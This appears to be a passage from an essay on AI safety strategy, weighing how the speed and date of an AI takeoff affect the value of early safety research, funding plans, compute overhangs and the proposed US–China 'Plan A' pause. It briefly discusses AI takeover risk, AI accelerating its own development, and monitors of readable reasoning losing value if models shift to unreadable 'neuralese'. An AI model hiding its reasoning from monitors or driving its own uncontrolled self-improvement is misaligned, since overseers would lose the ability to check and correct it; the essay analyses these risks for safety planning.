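AI researchers could also replace the method themselves during a takeoff. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). Developers with plenty of computing power can run very large models that reason in readable text. If progress comes from better software rather than more computing power, it may lead to smaller models that reason in neuralese, a form people cannot read. Early research on monitoring readable reasoning could then lose much of its value halfway through the takeoff.

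### What survives a change of method

Trained people, general tools and theory may keep more of their value. Cook and Corlouer built a second model around this idea. In it, resources such as skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge grow by 40 percent a year at first and by 20 percent later. Direct work, such as applying safety ideas to current systems, loses about 39 percent of its value each year.

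If the median AGI date is 2040 or 2050, the best plan at first puts no more than about 3 percent of accumulated resources into direct work each year, compared with 5 to 10 percent if the median is 2030. Under either plan, a funder would lose fairly little if a new method made earlier work less valuable, because most of the early investment would be in people and skills.

A slow takeoff gives experienced researchers more time to adapt. If they need two months to learn how the new systems work, they lose two thirds of a three-month late period but only a sixth of a year-long one. General skills therefore help more when a new method appears before takeoff than when one appears during it.

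Some tools transfer to new AI systems better than others. A test of whether an AI deceives people in conversation could still work on a system with a different internal design, but a map of one model's internal parts probably would not. Theory can apply even more widely, but it may contain assumptions that a new method makes false. For example, a theory about agents that maximise a simple score might not apply to language models.

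### Why later AI may mean a slower takeoff

Takeoff speed is also related to when AI arrives, and so to how much early work people can finish. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) gives two reasons why a later arrival probably means a slower takeoff. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* presents the same analysis.

An early takeoff is likely to be faster than a late one, for two reasons. First, AI could speed up its own progress in three ways: by improving its software, designing better chips, or helping factories produce more chips. Improving software is the fastest of these and probably the easiest to automate, so an early takeoff is likely to come mostly from better software. A late one is more likely to depend on factories, which take longer to build. Second, if each improvement in AI is difficult or expensive, AI will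 take longer both to reach human level and to get far beyond it.

Davidson's estimates show the same pattern. He originally assumed that training AGI would take about 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, and gave a 25 percent chance that AI would go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them in less than a year. If training took only about 10³¹ operations, AGI would be easier to build, and he would raise that chance to 40 percent.

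Forethought advises experienced researchers to focus on short timelines and funders to focus on dates nearer 2035. An earlier takeoff is probably also a faster one, so this advice implies that researchers should give more weight to fast takeoffs than funders do.

Whether an individual researcher should focus on an early or late takeoff depends on how much they could achieve in each case. Suppose they could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by 1 percentage point if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035. The note rates the future as more valuable in that case than if full automation comes in 2027. If both dates are equally likely, the researcher should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. The authors warn that if they had made the estimates on a different day, they might have found the future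 most valuable with the earliest date.

### The error from holding the date fixed

Many comparisons vary the speed of takeoff but not its date. Both graphs in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* assume that AI automates scientific research in 2028, though Cotra acknowledges in a footnote that a slower takeoff would probably also come later. This simplification does little harm in an illustration, but it can distort estimates of the value of early work.

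Suppose AGI is either easy to build, leading to a fast takeoff in 2030, or hard to build, leading to a slow one in 2040. If the safety field keeps growing by 21 percent a year, there will be 6.7 times as much early work by 2040 as by 2030. If the slow takeoff allows 100 units of late work, the ten extra years of growth only raise the ratio from 50:1 to 53:1. If it allows 5 units, the ratio nearly doubles, from 3:1 to 5.9:1.

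The error can also go the other way. Davidson found that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner because AI starts to speed up research earlier. In his model, shortening takeoff by two years delays AGI by three years. Takeoff therefore starts five years later, and the safety field would grow 2.6-fold in that time. If these were the years before the late period in the 50 to 1 example, early work would be worth 1/3.6 in the fast takeoff instead of 1/2, and the ratio would fall to 28 to 1.

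To correct a model with a fixed date, a modeller needs to know why takeoff speeds differ. If they differ mainly because nobody knows how hard AGI is to build, a fast takeoff leaves less time beforehand, so the model undervalues early work in fast-takeoff scenarios. If they differ mainly because nobody knows when AI will start to help with research, a fast takeoff leaves more time beforehand, so the model overvalues early work in those scenarios.

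A funder can also learn about takeoff speed by seeing when AI arrives. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2040, with a 50 percent chance of a fast takeoff in 2030 but only 10 percent in 2040. The overall chance is 30 percent, above the 14 percent break-even point from the logarithmic example, so the funder should spend now. If 2030 passes without AI, the chance falls to 10 percent and the funder should start saving. A funder who treated speed and date as independent would still use 30 percent and keep spending.

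Modellers can avoid this mistake by using the same inputs to generate both speed and date. The AI Futures Project's model does this, and so does Davidson's full report, available from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The report plots takeoff length against the year of full automation for many simulated futures. A funder could test a spending plan in each of these futures instead of using one average date and speed.

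### When delay stores up computing power

Bostrom warned that a later takeoff could also be faster if people delay it while computing power keeps growing. The accumulated capacity is called a compute overhang. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents this argument as a best guess at OpenAI's reasoning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, has given it as one reason to prefer that AGI come soon, with a slow takeoff. He also thought companies could coordinate more easily if AGI came soon.

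In July 2026, Forethought estimated how large the effect could be. Its post discusses Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China that would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 but let computing power grow. Total computing power would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the plan, estimates that each tenfold increase would make a later software-driven takeoff about five times as fast. The speed-up is therefore

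5^(number of tenfold increases)

If the agreement collapsed, a takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 would be 5² = 25 times faster in 2033, lasting about two weeks. In 2040 it would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster, lasting less than a day.

Early work can't easily make up for such a large change. Three years of 21 percent annual growth would make the safety field 77 percent larger, while the late period would shrink by 96 percent. But this comparison may understate the plan's value. During the pause, researchers could study AI that is already close to automating its own development, so their work might be almost as relevant as late work.

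Forethought's two posts are compatible because they describe different reasons for a late takeoff. If AI arrives late because it is hard to build, that is evidence that further progress will be slow too. If governments delay AI that companies could already build, it is no harder to build when the delay ends, and companies have more processors to build it with. A timing model therefore needs to treat deliberate delay separately from slow technical progress.

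Readers of the argument for short timelines disagreed about how large the downside of a pause would be. One assumed that better algorithms matter about as much as better hardware, and concluded that a six-month pause would shorten a later period of AI development by about three months. On that estimate, the pause is worthwhile only if later months are less than twice as useful as present ones. Another thought time during takeoff was ten times as useful for alignment research as time before it, which would mean the pause does more harm than good.

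Governments could avoid the overhang by limiting the construction of processors and letting software improve slowly. Forethought leans towards starting this way, partly because it would be easier to change course. If better software turned out to be too dangerous, governments could allow more processors, whereas it would be very hard to persuade companies to destroy data centres they had already built. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that progress through software might lead to neuralese sooner.

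### Changing the probability of a fast takeoff

Both kinds of pause aim to change how fast takeoff will be. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice to assume a fast takeoff therefore applies to technical work but not to strategy, because a strategist who assumed a fast takeoff would see no value in actions that could prevent it.

The logarithmic example supports the second half of this advice. In that example, the chance of success was 33 percent in a fast takeoff and 75 percent in a slow one. Moving one percentage point of probability from the fast to the slow takeoff therefore raises the overall chance of success by about 0.43 points. If a fast takeoff has a 20 percent chance, people would have to do about 40 percent more early work for the same gain, so even a small chance of slowing takeoff would be very valuable.

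At the medium setting on the S-shaped curve, the chance of success is also much higher in a slow takeoff (50 percent) than in a fast one (10 percent). But one more unit of preparedness now adds about 2.2 percentage points on average, while reducing the chance of a fast takeoff by one point adds only 0.4, about as much as a fifth of a unit of preparedness. Slowing takeoff is still worthwhile, but technical work is now a much stronger alternative. The first half of the advice fails in this case, because technical work is most valuable in the slow takeoff.

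Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of neuromorphic AI, which copies the structure of the brain and might be very hard to understand. That would make it more dangerous in a fast takeoff, but it might also be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They therefore suggest that people concerned about safety should perhaps prefer this kind of AI.

Some invented numbers show how uncertain this conclusion is. Suppose neuromorphic AI lowers the chance of a fast takeoff from 20 to 15 percent and the chance of success in a fast takeoff from 33 to 23 percent. The overall chance of success then rises by about 0.6 percentage points. But if such AI were also slightly harder to control in a slow takeoff, lowering the chance of success there by one percentage point, it would be the worse choice.

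One reader of the argument for short timelines objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology rather than on anyone's choice, but still favoured faster development. The reader imagined two equally likely worlds. In the first, the chance of survival is 1 percent if companies do not speed up and zero if they do. In the second, where computing overhangs matter, speeding up raises the chance from 5 to 50 percent. The average chance of survival is 25 percent with faster development and 3 percent without it, but almost all of the difference comes from the assumed gain in the second world. If speeding up raised the chance there to only 6 percent, the two policies would be equally good.

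Plan A is the most detailed current proposal for slowing takeoff. In the scenario from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan would prohibit rapid takeoffs driven by automated AI research and require the largest training projects to publish their methods. If the agreement broke down, each country could disable or destroy the other's new computing power.

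Forethought doubts that governments would carry out this threat. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. The United States would have a head start and could copy its best AI elsewhere before the attack. China might therefore choose to race instead of attacking.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. If a fast takeoff was already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if the chance of that was only 10 percent, because a shortage of computing power would have prevented a software-driven takeoff, adding more could make things much worse.

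Cook and Corlouer's model doesn't include the funder's influence over the date of AGI or the speed of takeoff. They suggest that the length of the alarm period could depend on the funder's influence, and expect that this would shift spending from research towards gaining influence. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a simulation of training runs to its model. The simulation lets users test policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development, and adding it also made takeoff somewhat slower in the model.

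Technical researchers can affect takeoff speed too. Cotton-Barratt and Ord worried that if safety researchers drew attention to how powerful self-improving AI could be, developers might be more likely to build it. Better oversight could have a similar effect, because a company that trusts its AI more may let it do more of the research that improves AI. So technical researchers who plan for a fast takeoff need to consider whether their work could cause one.
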